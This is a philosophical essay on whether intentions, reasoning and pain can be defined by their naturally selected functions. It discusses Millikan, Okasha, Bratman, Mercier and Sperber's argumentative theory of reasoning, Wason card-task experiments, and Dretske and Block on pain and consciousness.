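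Some biological purposes are not intentions. Millikan (2021), in *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, imagines that someone conditions her to blink by smiling whenever she does. Her blinking then has the biological purpose of producing smiles, but no thought of smiles, conscious or unconscious, makes her blink. An intention requires an inner representation of the goal or the surroundings, which the animal uses to achieve its purpose. A bee's dance indicates where the nectar is and directs other bees there in a single signal. People represent facts and goals separately, so they have to combine beliefs with desires to form an intention.

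This makes Millikan's account of intention brain-centred. A whole-organism theorist could borrow the idea of derived functions but assign them to the woman's conduct, so that her searching and typing have the function of getting her a seat. In *Intentions and Representations*, Gallagher (2024) discusses Kathy Wilkes, who was unsure whether inner representations exist but thought it useful to keep attributing intentions to whole persons.

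Millikan gives two arguments that intentions have biological purposes. One is that if our intentions weren't biological purposes, the whole apparatus of belief, desire and inference, so far as it produces intentions, would be an accidental by-product of systems that evolved for something else, which seems incredible. The argument makes it likely that the apparatus has a function, but it doesn't show that each intention has a function that matches its content. Someone could hold that the apparatus exists to keep us fed and safe, while the content of a particular intention comes from its links to other thoughts.

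The other argument returns to Kripke's puzzle. If a person represents her purpose to herself, something must determine how that representation is to guide her. That can't always be another represented purpose, because the series would never end. So some unrepresented purposes must determine how our representations are to guide us, and biology offers an account of what those purposes are. This is the better argument, although it leaves a great deal open. Millikan says that psychologists have to discover which general rules turn ordinary schooling into the ability to mean plus. The same is true of the rules that turn a wish to see one's sister into a plan.

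### Explaining what someone does by its purpose

In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan explores the idea that explaining people's actions by their intentions resembles explaining what machines and organs do. For example, a woman is looking at an airline's website because she intends to fly to Lisbon. Similarly, the door of a washing machine is locked because the machine hasn't finished spinning, and a bear is asleep because it is winter, when bears normally sleep. Each explanation places a puzzling fact within a process that has a purpose. Failures can be explained this way too, as when a car goes through a red light because its brakes failed. Millikan follows Philip Pettit in calling these "normalizing explanations".

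If the woman clicks on the wrong date and books a seat for Saturday, her intention to fly on Friday still helps to explain what she was doing. This kind of explanation doesn't need a law that people who intend to fly on Friday book flights for Friday, even one that holds only when other things are equal. Millikan doubts that any such law could cover all creatures with intentions, because creatures made of different materials would need different conditions to succeed.

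The drawback is that intentions lose some of their causal importance. A state in the woman's brain is an intention partly because of its history, and its history can't move her fingers now. Millikan accepts that reasons, as such, are not causes. On her view, someone who gives a reason points to a physical cause without describing it, much as we can explain a man's brown hair by his genes without knowing how the genes work. The state in the woman's brain causes her to type, but its being an intention to fly does not. Most people would say that she typed because she intended to fly, and would mean more than that a state in her brain caused the typing. A causal-role functionalist can't easily give them more either, because explaining her typing by a state defined partly as one that leads to such typing is uninformative.

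### Purposes of parts and goals of wholes

Millikan says that following the formula is a purpose of the hoverfly's turning mechanism, and "hence of the hoverfly". The step from mechanism to animal needs some defence, since selected functions normally belong to traits. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, distinguishes the functions of traits from the goals of organisms. A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. Behaviour can have both, and we can usually restate its goal as the animal's. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place, that is the swallow's goal in flying south.

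The goal and the function of a behaviour often coincide, but not always. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Larry Wright claimed that experiments with artificial light show that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, whereas the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks Wright got the biology slightly wrong, and that the function is more likely to be avoiding predators. On either account, the plankton respond to light but benefit from something that varies with it. Millikan could treat them like the hoverfly and say that, if staying in dim light is how they avoid predators, responding to light is a proximal purpose and avoiding predators is a distal one.

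Okasha's other examples give more reason to doubt the "hence". In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that prevents them from producing any sperm with a Y chromosome, so they produce far fewer viable sperm. The trait spread because it benefits the X chromosome, at the male's expense. So something in the fly has the selected function of disrupting its sperm, but this is hardly one of the fly's own goals. Okasha concludes that we can treat an organism as having goals only if it has "unity of purpose", which requires that its traits evolved to contribute to a single overall goal, its survival and reproduction. Most organisms come close, because they have evolved ways of suppressing conflict among their genes.

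Even an organism with unity of purpose may intend nothing. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may say that they want the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha considers this a useful metaphor for the behaviour's function, since a bee's nervous system is too simple for the bee to want this. A human goal is different because a mental representation of it produces the action. His distinction supports whole-organism theorists' claim that goals belong to the organism, but they still need inner representations to explain those goals. He suspects that people may project goals onto much of nature, and thinks that if goal-directed processes have anything real in common, it is most likely an inner representation of the goal.

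### A vow, a cancelled trip and a sleeping neighbour

A young man with no children takes a vow of celibacy and keeps it for life. In the metaphorical sense that Okasha describes, his goal as an organism is to reproduce. Carrying out his intention to stay celibate prevents him from doing so, so calling that intention a biological purpose sounds perverse.

A biological purpose need not benefit the animal that has it. In Millikan's example, a rat that falls ill with an infection shortly after eating corn acquires the purpose of avoiding the taste of corn, although corn is harmless and the rat may starve if there is nothing else to eat. A biological purpose also need not be natural in the everyday sense. A circus poodle that rides a bicycle for its dinner is using the same abilities that got its ancestors their dinners, so riding the bicycle is one of its biological purposes.

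Derived functions don't always follow the animal's actual experience in this way, though. When a duckling imprints on a farmer, its memory still has the function of helping it find its mother. Similarly, the celibate's intention might have the function of benefiting him or his relatives, and not celibacy. Millikan can reply that it has both functions, with celibacy as the means to the benefit. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) says that the systems responsible for desires have the job of producing desires whose fulfilment would benefit us, and then of being moved by those desires to fulfil them. If intentions work in the same way, the systems behind the celibate's intention may fail at the first job and succeed at the second. When we say that he intends to be celibate, we describe what the intention is supposed to bring about directly. This reply seems right, but it means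 that selection explains only why the man's intention has a purpose at all, and we need a theory of content to explain why that purpose is celibacy.

Intentions that nobody acts on are less of a problem. If the woman intends to fly on Friday and a strike closes the airport, her intention still had a function, though it never performed it, just as most sperm never fertilize an egg. Millikan thinks most of our desires may never be satisfied, and some, such as the desire to square the circle, never could be. These desires still have functions because the systems that produce desires spread as a result of people sometimes fulfilling them. Such cases are harder for a whole-organism account, since there may be no relevant conduct to describe. Its defenders can appeal to what the woman was prepared to do on Friday and how she arranged the rest of her week.

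Not every unfulfilled intention is a failure. Suppose a woman intends to visit her sister but gives up the trip when her sister calls to say she will be away. Nothing has gone wrong with the woman. By contrast, a heart that stops pumping because circumstances have changed has failed to perform its function. So the function of an intention must be something like bringing about what it represents unless the person finds good reason to give up the intention. A teleofunctionalist then has to explain what counts as good reason.

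The third case is an outcome that someone foresees but doesn't intend. The woman knows that her suitcase will wake the neighbour when she leaves at five in the morning. She intends to leave but not to wake him. Millikan makes a similar distinction in her account of animal behaviour. A mouse on her kitchen floor runs away from a cat, and in the same movement towards a broom and towards London. The behaviour counts as running away from the cat because such running helped the mouse's ancestors by getting them away from predators, not by bringing them closer to London.

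This can't be the whole explanation for the woman, because neither leaving for this flight nor waking this neighbour has an evolutionary history. The difference must lie in her representations. Millikan borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which the same list of groceries can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory. If the bag doesn't match the shopping list, the mistake is in the bag, but if it doesn't match the inventory, the mistake is in the list. The woman's intention to leave is like the shopping list, and her belief that she will wake the neighbour is like the inventory. If he sleeps through the noise, her belief was false, but her intention hasn't failed.

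That gives the right result, and it agrees with Millikan's remark that an action's effects must be "intended, or at least foreseen", so waking the neighbour can count as something she does even if she doesn't intend it. The test is less useful when people disagree about what someone intended. If the neighbour suspects that she meant to wake him, he can't find out by asking whether her intention would have failed had he slept on, because he would already need to know what she intended.

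### Planning and commitment

Michael Bratman offers a way to settle such questions by looking at how people plan. In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, he argues that an intention involves a commitment, which distinguishes it from a strong desire or a combination of desire and belief. The woman may want to spend the weekend in both Lisbon and Oslo, but she can't sensibly intend to do both. Once she has settled on Lisbon, she stops comparing it with Oslo unless something new comes up. Her intention also gives her further problems to solve, such as how to reach the airport by six, and rules out other plans, so she turns down an invitation to lunch on Friday.

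This provides a test for the neighbour's suspicion. If she intended to wake him, she would have to think about how to do it, and she would reject a quieter suitcase. If she only foresaw waking him, she would have no reason to do either. The test doesn't depend on natural selection, so a person with no evolutionary history, or a language model with intention-like states, could in principle pass it.

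Millikan says much less about commitment. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, she suggests that human intentions probably direct action and describe the person's own future at once, "so that one can plan around it". This fits Bratman's account quite well, because the woman can decline lunch on Friday only if she expects to be in Lisbon. But someone might predict her own actions accurately and still reconsider them every ten minutes, so the stability that Bratman describes needs a separate explanation.

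It is also doubtful that everything we call an intention involves planning. Millikan allows for intentional purposes much simpler than ours, and Okasha describes tests that an animal might pass without planning ahead. In Anthony Dickinson's tests, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then makes the food less attractive. If the rat keeps pressing, Dickinson calls its behaviour a habit. For its action to count as goal-directed, the rat must also be able to learn that a different action now produces the food. Dickinson argues that rats meet both conditions, though Okasha thinks the second is too strict. Behaviour that looks planned may not be planned. Hunting *Portia* spiders seem to survey the ground and plan a detour to their prey, but experiments indicate that they steer from moment to moment by the horizontal lines they can see.

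People say that a dog intends to get the sausage off the table without meaning that it has ruled out other plans. So "intends" seems to cover acting for the sake of a represented goal as well as being committed to a plan. Derived functions account quite well for goals. To account for commitment, a teleofunctionalist can say that intentions also have the function of keeping plans stable, so a man who soon drops every plan still has intentions, but they fail to perform this function. A causal-role functionalist would have to count his intentions as atypical, and if he never kept to a plan, it would be unclear why these states were intentions at all.

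Bratman argues that commitment is useful. People have limited time to think, and settling some questions in advance helps them do better over the long run and coordinate with each other. Selection therefore plausibly favoured a capacity for sticking to plans, but this argument doesn't supply the documented history that Proust requires. People may instead keep to their plans because others taught them to, or because reconsidering is tiring. Learning could still give the habit a function if the habit lasted because it helped them, but that function would come from each person's own history, not their ancestors'.

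## Is reasoning fixed by what it was selected to do?

A man at a roulette table sees red come up six times and concludes that black is due. He is wrong, because earlier spins don't affect the next one, but most people would still say that he reasoned to that conclusion. They wouldn't say so if he expected black because of a blow to the head. A teleofunctionalist can explain the difference by defining reasoning as the exercise of a capacity with a certain selected function. The man's inference still counts as reasoning because it came from that capacity, even though the capacity failed on this occasion, just as a diseased heart is still a heart.

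On this definition, people could reason badly most of the time. Millikan says that if humans are rational animals, rationality is a biological norm for them, but this leaves open how often they meet it. Reasoning may have begun as an unreliable addition to cruder ways of controlling behaviour, which limited the damage when it failed. She is confident, though, that human cognitive systems produce good inferences when they function normally. Whether she is right depends on what reasoning was selected to do.

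### Two hypotheses about the function of reasoning

On the classical view, which goes back to Descartes and the ancient Greeks, reasoning exists to improve the individual's own beliefs and decisions. Daniel Kahneman, for example, holds that slow, conscious reasoning corrects the mistakes of quick intuition. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), propose that the main function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade other people and to evaluate theirs.

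By "function" Mercier and Sperber mean what a trait was selected to do, and they allow that a trait can have several functions. Human feet are for both walking and running, but their flat posture suits walking better, which is good evidence that walking is their main function. Similarly, Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning sometimes corrects an intuition, but think that its design suits argument better.

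They also use "reasoning" narrowly. Someone who remembers putting her keys in her coat, and so assumes they are still there, has made an inference without considering any reasons. If a friend doubts her and she explains why the keys must be there, she is reasoning, because she is now aware of premises that support a conclusion.

Mercier and Sperber think reasoning evolved because listeners can learn a great deal from other people but risk being misled. A listener who rejects everything surprising is safe but misses valuable information. A speaker the listener doesn't trust can start from premises the listener already accepts and show that accepting them but rejecting the conclusion would be incoherent. If the listener can tell good arguments from bad ones, both benefit.

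There is hardly any archaeological evidence that early humans argued, so this hypothesis can't meet Proust's demand for a documented history of selection. Mercier and Sperber rely instead on predictions about how people reason now. If the hypothesis is right, people will reason best when arguing with someone who disagrees, look mainly for arguments that support their own side, and judge other people's arguments more carefully than their own.

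### Four cards, alone and in groups

The usual test is a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The proposed rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true? The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 is irrelevant, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number, but many people choose it and leave the 7 alone.

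Only about 10% of people working alone solve the puzzle, and paying them doesn't help. When Moshman and Geil had students discuss it in small groups in 1998, the success rate was between 70% and 80%. Later experiments found smaller gaps. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, found success rates of 9% for individuals and 50% for groups, and Mercier and colleagues found 20% and 63% in 2016. *Why is dialogical solving of a logical problem more effective than individual solving?* (2011) compared 59 students working alone with 32 pairs, and the pairs did better.

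Mercier and Sperber argue that the others don't simply copy whoever seems cleverest, because in the transcripts most people change their minds only once someone has thoroughly convinced them that they were wrong. Picking the right person to copy would also be hard, since general intelligence correlates only 0.33 with success on the puzzle. In some group experiments nobody had the right answer at the start, and the group assembled it from the correct parts of several wrong ones.

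But argument may not be essential. When Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced the discussions with competitive auctions, which gave participants conflicting incentives, people still learned about as much. The researchers attribute this to feedback from payoffs and to pooled information. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford, 2024) analysed 500 online group discussions of the puzzle and found that groups with more cognitive diversity tended to do better. That could be because their members argued more, or because they had more ideas to choose from.

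The classical view is also consistent with these results. If reasoning exists to improve each person's beliefs, several people who check each other's work should still do better than one. The puzzle also has an answer that anyone can recognize as correct once they understand the reasoning, and groups do less well on problems that lack such an answer. When everyone in a group already agrees, discussion tends to make their shared opinion more extreme. Moshman himself concluded in a later review that groups are sometimes more rational than any of their members and sometimes less.

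### Judging your own argument as a stranger's

The prediction about careful and careless judgement separates the two hypotheses better. Someone who wants true beliefs should check her own arguments at least as strictly as other people's, whereas someone who wants to persuade can leave the checking to her audience. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of this in which 237 people online chose answers to five logic problems and explained each choice. They then saw each problem again with an answer and argument presented as someone else's, and could change their minds.

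In one of the five problems, participants saw their own answer and argument presented as another person's, and a different answer presented as their own. Of those who didn't notice the swap, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when it supported a wrong answer (66%) than when it supported the right one (41%).

People might have done better simply because they were seeing the problem a second time. To test this, Trouche and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 174 people gave a quick answer and were then asked to justify it. Most kept their first answer, and they were about as likely to abandon a right answer (13%) as a wrong one (17%). The researchers later presented participants' own arguments to them as someone else's. Those who didn't notice rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones. So judging what they took to be someone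 else's argument had helped them, while thinking about the problem again had not.

About half the participants in each experiment said they had noticed the switch, and the researchers left them out of these figures. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that these people tended to do well on the problems, so the rest may not have been paying much attention. Inattention could explain why the rest missed the switch, but not why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. Still, the result may not hold for better reasoners.

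The "stranger" also always disagreed with the answer participants believed they had given, so the experiments can't separate the effects of authorship and disagreement. Trouche and colleagues think people judge any argument leniently if they already accept its conclusion. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report a related experiment in which people judged equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect their verdicts. This suggests that disagreement makes people careful, and that whose argument it is matters less.

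### Is a bias towards one's own side a malfunction?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Mercier and Sperber think it helps reasoning perform its function, whereas the classical view treats it as a flaw. If two people disagree and each finds the best case for one side, they divide the work, and each can then judge the other's case. Neither needs to begin with a strong argument, because the other's objections will show where it is weak.

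The same bias does harm when nobody argues back. A man thinking alone about leaving his job may find one reason after another to leave. If Mercier and Sperber are right, his capacity for reasoning is working as it should, but in circumstances where it tends to mislead him. In the same way, a straight stick partly in water looks bent even to someone with perfect eyesight, because healthy eyes don't correct for refraction.

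The psychologist Gary Marcus suggests that confirmation bias may have no function and may instead be a by-product of how memory works. People retrieve memories by matching them to a context, so they easily recall cases that fit a belief but have no straightforward way to search for cases that don't. But when researchers presented mock jurors with a verdict they hadn't chosen, nearly all could find arguments against it. People can evidently find contrary arguments when they have a use for them, so the way memory works is at most part of the explanation.

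Even on Mercier and Sperber's view, reasoning can't be only for persuasion. If speakers usually misled their listeners, people would stop listening. Mercier and Sperber think reasoning persisted because it increased the amount and quality of information people could share. So true belief still matters on their view, but it comes from the exchange between people, not from each person's reasoning alone.

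### Does selection favour true beliefs?

Stephen Stich objected that "natural selection does not care about truth; it cares only about reproductive success". An animal that takes every rustle for a predator will usually be wrong, but it may live longer than one that waits to make sure. If Stich is right, we can't assume that a capacity for forming beliefs has the function of forming true ones, and we can't appeal to evolution to show that people must be rational. Stich (1985) had already argued that experiments such as Wason's could in principle show that people are irrational, and that philosophical arguments to the contrary fail.

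Millikan (2010), in *It is likely misbelief never has a function*, replies that in the same sense selection doesn't always favor digesting food, since animals sometimes vomit, yet the stomach is surely for digestion. Something can also fail often and still have a function. A barnacle may sweep its foot through the water 110 times before it catches a microscopic meal. She thinks our ancestors formed fairly reliable beliefs about what was in front of them and much less reliable ones about distant things, where mistakes did them little harm.

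This reply shows only that frequent error doesn't rule out true belief as the function. For true belief to be the function, the true beliefs, however rare, must explain why the capacity spread. They plausibly do for the nervous animal, as with the vervet monkeys' eagle call. A better example for Stich would be a kind of belief that spread because it helped people when it was false.

McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, looked for such examples. To count, a false belief had to be a real belief, not just a cautious way of acting, and it had to have been systematically useful in the evolutionary past. It also had to be useful in itself, not a by-product of something else that was useful. A car mirror that makes other cars look further away than they are would fail this last test, because the distortion is only a side effect of the wider view. An alarm clock that set itself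 ten minutes fast every night without its owner knowing would come closer, because the error itself would get the owner out of bed.

Of the candidates they considered, only "positive illusions" passed. These are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself or one's prospects, such as a patient's belief that he will certainly recover. Marcus thinks they may just result from confirmation bias. Wilson and Lynn (2010) expect useful false beliefs to be common, but consider this a weak example. Millikan doubts it too, because although people who overestimate their abilities do succeed more often, steroids also improve performance and aren't good for people. She also asks why selection didn't simply give people stronger motivation, if false beliefs evolved to make them try harder.

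McKay and Dennett (2009), in *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, answered that some of their critics were too attached to the presumption that false beliefs are harmful. But even if McKay and Dennett are right about positive illusions, this affects only a small class of beliefs. Millikan allows that a mechanism with another purpose could in principle use certain beliefs whether or not they were true, although she sees no convincing evidence that one exists. If one did, the capacity that produces beliefs could still have the general function of producing true ones.

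### Would the everyday verdicts change?

Even if Mercier and Sperber's hypothesis proved true, people would probably still say that the roulette player reasoned badly, because six reds don't make black more likely. They could have said so long before Darwin. A salesman who persuades a customer with a fallacy has still reasoned badly. A woman who gives up her own claim after thinking through both sides of a dispute may have reasoned very well, even though she lost the argument.

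A teleofunctionalist might hope at least to use selected functions to decide which standards apply to reasoning. Dewey's *Arbitrating Norms for Reasoning Tasks* describes a problem this method would have to solve. Psychologists mark answers as correct or incorrect by some norm, but any number of norms could apply to the same task, and there seems to be no principled way to choose between them. In Wason's puzzle, choosing the 4 is wrong by the standards of logic, but someone might prefer to judge a choice by how informative the card is likely to be. If we knew what reasoning evolved for, we could use that to decide which norm best describes the capacity's success, but not whether a particular conclusion follows from its premises. For example, if selection had favoured overconfidence, an overconfident person's conclusions would still go beyond the evidence.

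The hypothesis is more likely to affect who counts as reasoning at all. People say that a dog worked out which door its owner would come through. Mercier and Sperber find no evidence of reasoning in animals or in children who can't yet speak, so they would say that the dog only made an inference. This already follows from their narrow definition of reasoning, whatever reasoning is for. But if the capacity evolved for exchanging arguments, that would be another reason to distinguish the dog's inference from reasoning. A mathematician who works alone would still be reasoning, because she uses the same capacity as people who argue.

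Learning can bring a teleofunctional account closer to the everyday standard. A scientist may learn to look for evidence against her own hypotheses, and keep the habit because it catches her mistakes. On Garson's rule, catching mistakes is then a function of the habit, so the habit fails when she ignores awkward data, even if the capacity she inherited does not. But a man who never learned the habit reasons just as badly when he ignores the same data, and if Mercier and Sperber are right, everything in him may still be performing its function.

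## Can feelings be defined by their selected functions?

A woman who burns her hand on a hot pan drops the pan, forgets about dinner, holds her hand under cold water and uses only the other hand for a week. A teleofunctionalist can define pain as a state that natural selection favoured because, in such situations, it protected her ancestors' injured tissue by changing the whole animal's priorities.

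Fear can be defined similarly, as a state that selection favoured because it made animals stop what they were doing and deal with a threat. The definition shouldn't mention any particular response, because different threats call for different ones. The vervet monkeys in Papineau's example run up trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up for an eagle alarm and look down for a snake alarm. He thinks they plausibly have three kinds of brain state, each of which guides the response to one predator. If a monkey is afraid in all three cases, its fear must be something these cases share. A whole-organism theorist will say that the monkey as a whole is in the same condition each time, ready to escape and no longer interested in food.

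The word "fear" also covers calmer states. Someone who fears that the bus has gone may feel no alarm. Papineau groups fears with hopes and conjectures, which represent possibilities without presenting them as facts. A definition of fear based on escaping threats doesn't obviously cover these calmer fears.

Many philosophers instead identify pain with a representation. *Strong representationalism and bodily sensations* (Coninx 2021) describes the view that pain is nothing more than the representation of actual or potential tissue damage. On this view, pain in an undamaged back is a kind of illusion, because the representation is false. If pain is a state for changing priorities, it can be useless but not false. Everyday speech seems to favour this second view. If a man says a white wall is red, he is wrong, but if he says his back hurts, a scan that finds no damage doesn't prove him wrong.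 A representationalist can reply that he is reporting his experience, which exists even if it misrepresents his back. Aydede (2009) argues that feeling pain isn't perceiving damage at all, because perception feeds into our concepts in a different way.

Colin Klein and Manolo Martínez keep the idea of an inner signal but treat it as a command to protect part of the body. *Is Pain Representational?* explains that such a command can be satisfied or not, but can't be true or false. This is a brain-centred version of the protective definition. A whole-organism theorist would assign the protective function to the woman's guarding of her hand, or to her capacity to respond to injury in this way.

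### Injury without pain

Casser, in *The Function of Pain*, describes Miss C., a patient who never felt pain. She bit off the tip of her tongue and suffered third-degree burns from kneeling on a hot radiator. Bad postures and awkward sleeping positions didn't hurt her either, and her knees, hip and spine gradually degenerated and became infected. She died at 29.

We would expect Miss C.'s injuries if the protective definition were right, and they suggest that much of the protection comes from slight pains that make people shift their weight. But we would expect the same injuries if pain were for informing people about damage, since she lacked that information too. The case also doesn't show that the hurting itself protects people. If she lacked both the feeling and the nerve signals that normally lead to it, the loss of either could explain her injuries.

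Injuries that don't hurt at the time help separate the two functions. At Anzio in the Second World War, Henry Beecher found that only one in three severely wounded soldiers who reached the field hospital asked for morphine. In a study after the Yom Kippur War, most of the Israeli soldiers who had lost a limb said it was painless at first, and some felt no pain for up to nine hours. They weren't in shock and knew what had happened. At an emergency clinic in Montreal, more than a quarter of the patients interviewed said they felt no pain when injured.

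Mechanisms in the spinal cord and brainstem can block or amplify injury signals on their way to the brain. Casser compares them to a gate, and argues that no other sense works like this. If you stare at a cross in the middle of a drawing, the rest of the drawing may fade from view, but only after you have seen it. By contrast, the pain system can block signals from a wound that a soldier doesn't yet know about. This blocking would serve no purpose in a system whose main function was to inform, but it would be useful in a system for setting priorities, because an injured animal with a predator behind it should escape before it rests.

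This is good but not conclusive evidence that pain isn't mainly for informing. The gate may belong to a separate mechanism that sometimes overrides the one that detects damage, much as a car alarm still has the function of warning its owner even if the owner can switch it off. Casser treats the two mechanisms as one system. He adds that researchers have found gating in mammals, birds, amphibians, fish and arthropods, and that some forms may go back half a billion years, so informing may never have been pain's main function.

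Casser's other complaint also counts against the protective definition. To find out what selection favoured pain for, a biologist would need evidence, which nobody has, of when pain first appeared and whether the relevant trait is the experience of hurting, the nerve pathways or both. Proust made a similar demand about mental functions in general, and Casser says it is also a problem for those who treat pain as a command. Pain could also have a different function. Brown (2026), for example, suggests that pain marks the neural pathways that cause behaviour as salient, and so serves as a ground for later decisions without causing them.

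### Pain without injury

Persisting pain affects about 20% of people, and much of it comes from changes in the nervous system without corresponding damage. Coninx uses this figure against philosophers who say that pain represents damage because the two reliably go together, with only rare exceptions. The figure is less of a problem for a definition based on selected functions. A phantom pain in an amputated leg protects nothing, but it comes from a mechanism that spread because pain protected tissue. Under this definition, it is still pain even though it fails to perform its function, however common such failures are. A representationalist can give the same answer by appealing to what pain was selected to represent.

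Other pains without injury don't look like failures. Healthy people's muscles start to hurt during exercise long before damage is likely. The same injury hurts less when people expect relief or have the support of someone close, and more when they are anxious. Coninx concludes that the benefits of pain are too varied to fit "representing damage". They may also be too varied to fit "protecting injured tissue". A teleofunctionalist could widen the definition to "protecting the body", but itches and hunger also protect the body, so it would no longer distinguish pain from them.

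People with pain asymbolia say that they feel pain but don't mind it. Coninx notes that such cases have persuaded many philosophers that the sensory side of pain, such as its location and intensity, can occur without its unpleasantness. If pain is a single state whose function is to change priorities, these patients have pain that fails to perform its function, which agrees with what they say. But the two sides of pain may depend on different mechanisms, one for locating an injury and one for making the animal care about it. If so, the first mechanism might be working normally in these patients while the state that changes priorities is missing, and the definition would imply that they aren't in pain, contrary to their reports. To decide between these conclusions, we would have to know which mechanism selection favoured for which effect.

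### Can selection explain how pain feels?

In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) distinguishes what it is like to be in a state from the state's availability for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. When the woman puts dinner aside to look after her hand, her pain is guiding what she does. We could apparently describe this role completely without explaining why the pain hurts. In *Pain and Unintelligent Design*, McGinn raises the related question of whether pain needs to hurt as much as it does to keep us out of danger.

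Fred Dretske tried to derive the feeling from the function. As Skokowski, in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, explains, Dretske holds that all mental facts are representational facts, and that these in turn are facts about informational functions. For sensory experience, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. How an experience feels depends on which properties it represents things as having.
2. A sensory state represents what it has the function of indicating.
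3. Sensory systems get these functions from natural selection.
4. So how an experience feels depends on natural selection.

On this account, a tomato looks red to someone because her visual state has the function of indicating red. In *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, McIntyre contrasts Dretske with the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who thought that experiences are intrinsically about something. For Dretske, whether an experience is about something depends partly on things outside the person.

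Casser's evidence makes it hard to apply the argument to pain, because Dretske needs pain to have the function of informing us about damage. He can't switch to the function of protecting tissue, because that isn't an informational function.

Block's objections are more general. According to *Colour Inversion Problems for Representationalism*, a representationalist has to deny that anyone could have an experience that feels yellow but represents blue. Critics have therefore looked for cases in which how an experience feels doesn't match what it represents. One is John Locke's inverted spectrum. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, strawberries and ripe tomatoes produce the experiences that grass and cucumbers actually produce, and vice versa. A person whose experiences had always been inverted could pick ripe fruit as well as anyone else. Selection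 would not have favoured or disfavoured such people, so their visual states could have the same functions as ours and yet feel different, which Dretske would have to deny.

Block (1990), in *Inverted Earth*, imagines a planet where everything has the complementary colour to its counterpart on Earth. The sky is yellow and grass is red, but people there call the sky "blue" and grass "green". In Bartlett's retelling, in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, scientists knock you out and put colour-inverting lenses in your eyes, and you wake up on Inverted Earth. The lenses cancel out the changed colours, so the sky looks the same to you as it always has. At first, your experience represents the yellow sky as blue. But on theories that tie content to a person's normal environment, it must eventually represent the sky as yellow. If how the experience feels depends on what it represents,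 the sky must then start to look yellow to you. Yet it seems that nothing about your experience would change.

A theory based on evolution can reply that your visual states keep the function of indicating blue because your ancestors evolved on Earth, so you go on misperceiving the sky for the rest of your life. This reply is less secure if functions can also arise within a lifetime. On Garson's rule, synapses that survived competition on Inverted Earth might acquire new functions there. The reply also makes how the sky looks depend on where your ancestors lived, which leads to the Swampman problem. *Inverted earth* (Speaks, 2009) also discusses this connection.

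Block thinks bodily sensations are a problem for representationalists as well. In a passage quoted in *bodily sensations 2* (2009), he says that an orgasm is impressive but the thought that there is an orgasm is not. Similarly, a patient under local anaesthetic can watch a surgeon cut her hand and know that the tissue is damaged without feeling pain. A representationalist can limit the theory to comparisons within a single sense, so that it no longer implies that a thought and a sensation with the same content feel alike. But then something besides content must explain why the sensation hurts and the thought doesn't, which is what we wanted to know about pain.

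Papineau rejects Dretske's first step. He argues that conscious states represent things, but not because of their conscious properties, whereas some philosophers hold that the conscious nature of seeing a tree includes representing a tree. On Papineau's view, a state with exactly the same conscious properties could have represented something else, or nothing. He can therefore accept that your experience on Inverted Earth comes to represent a different colour while feeling the same. Applied to pain, this means that selection may explain what a pain represents or what it is for, but not the hurting itself. Papineau's view avoids Block's objections but leaves the feeling for some other theory to explain.

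### Could one of two duplicates fail to hurt?

Suppose chance assembles an exact duplicate of the woman, and both burn their hands, cry out and drop the pan. If selected functions determine how a state feels, the woman feels pain and her duplicate feels nothing, though no examination of their bodies could reveal any difference. Yet a doctor would hardly consider the duplicate's ancestry when deciding whether to give her morphine.

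Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, assumes it is a law of nature that physically identical brains have the same experiences. He uses this assumption in an argument adapted from David Chalmers. Blocky is a man whose brain is just like yours, except that a vast set of computer spreadsheets does the work of his visual cortex, giving the rest of his brain exactly the outputs that a natural cortex would. Flipping a switch replaces the spreadsheets with your own visual cortex, and flipping it again puts them back. Pelczar argues that the switch doesn't affect what Blocky believes, so Blocky goes on believing that his experience is steady. If his experience came and went, a sane and sober man would be missing a dramatic change in it, which Pelczar thinks is impossible. He concludes that Blocky's visual experience must be the same with the spreadsheets as with the cortex.

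We can use the same switch to test the idea that feelings depend on selection history. In this version, an exact copy of Blocky's visual cortex, formed by chance, replaces the spreadsheets. If the idea is right, his visual experience should disappear whenever the copy is connected. Yet he would never notice, even though the rest of his brain has a normal history. A defender of Dretske could say that people don't notice such changes, but this would make us strangely ignorant of our own experience.

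Dretske responded by accepting the result about duplicates. He imagined a whirlwind assembling a molecule-for-molecule copy of his Toyota. The needle of the copy's fuel gauge moves with the fuel level, but nothing has given it the function of indicating that level, so Dretske says it doesn't represent the level. He expects us to agree about the gauge and then to say the same about a duplicate person. The example may persuade us about representation, but it gives little support to the same conclusion about pain, because nobody thought that the original gauge felt anything.

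A teleofunctionalist could instead say that a state's history determines whether it is pain or fear, while the body's present condition determines how it feels. This fits Papineau's view, and it seems the better response because it lets the duplicate hurt. But it implies that the duplicate hurts without being in pain as the theory defines it, which is awkward because people ordinarily think that anyone who hurts is in pain. A teleofunctionalist can avoid this implication by limiting the definition to actual creatures, all of which have ancestors, but that doesn't explain why ancestry should matter to whether something hurts.

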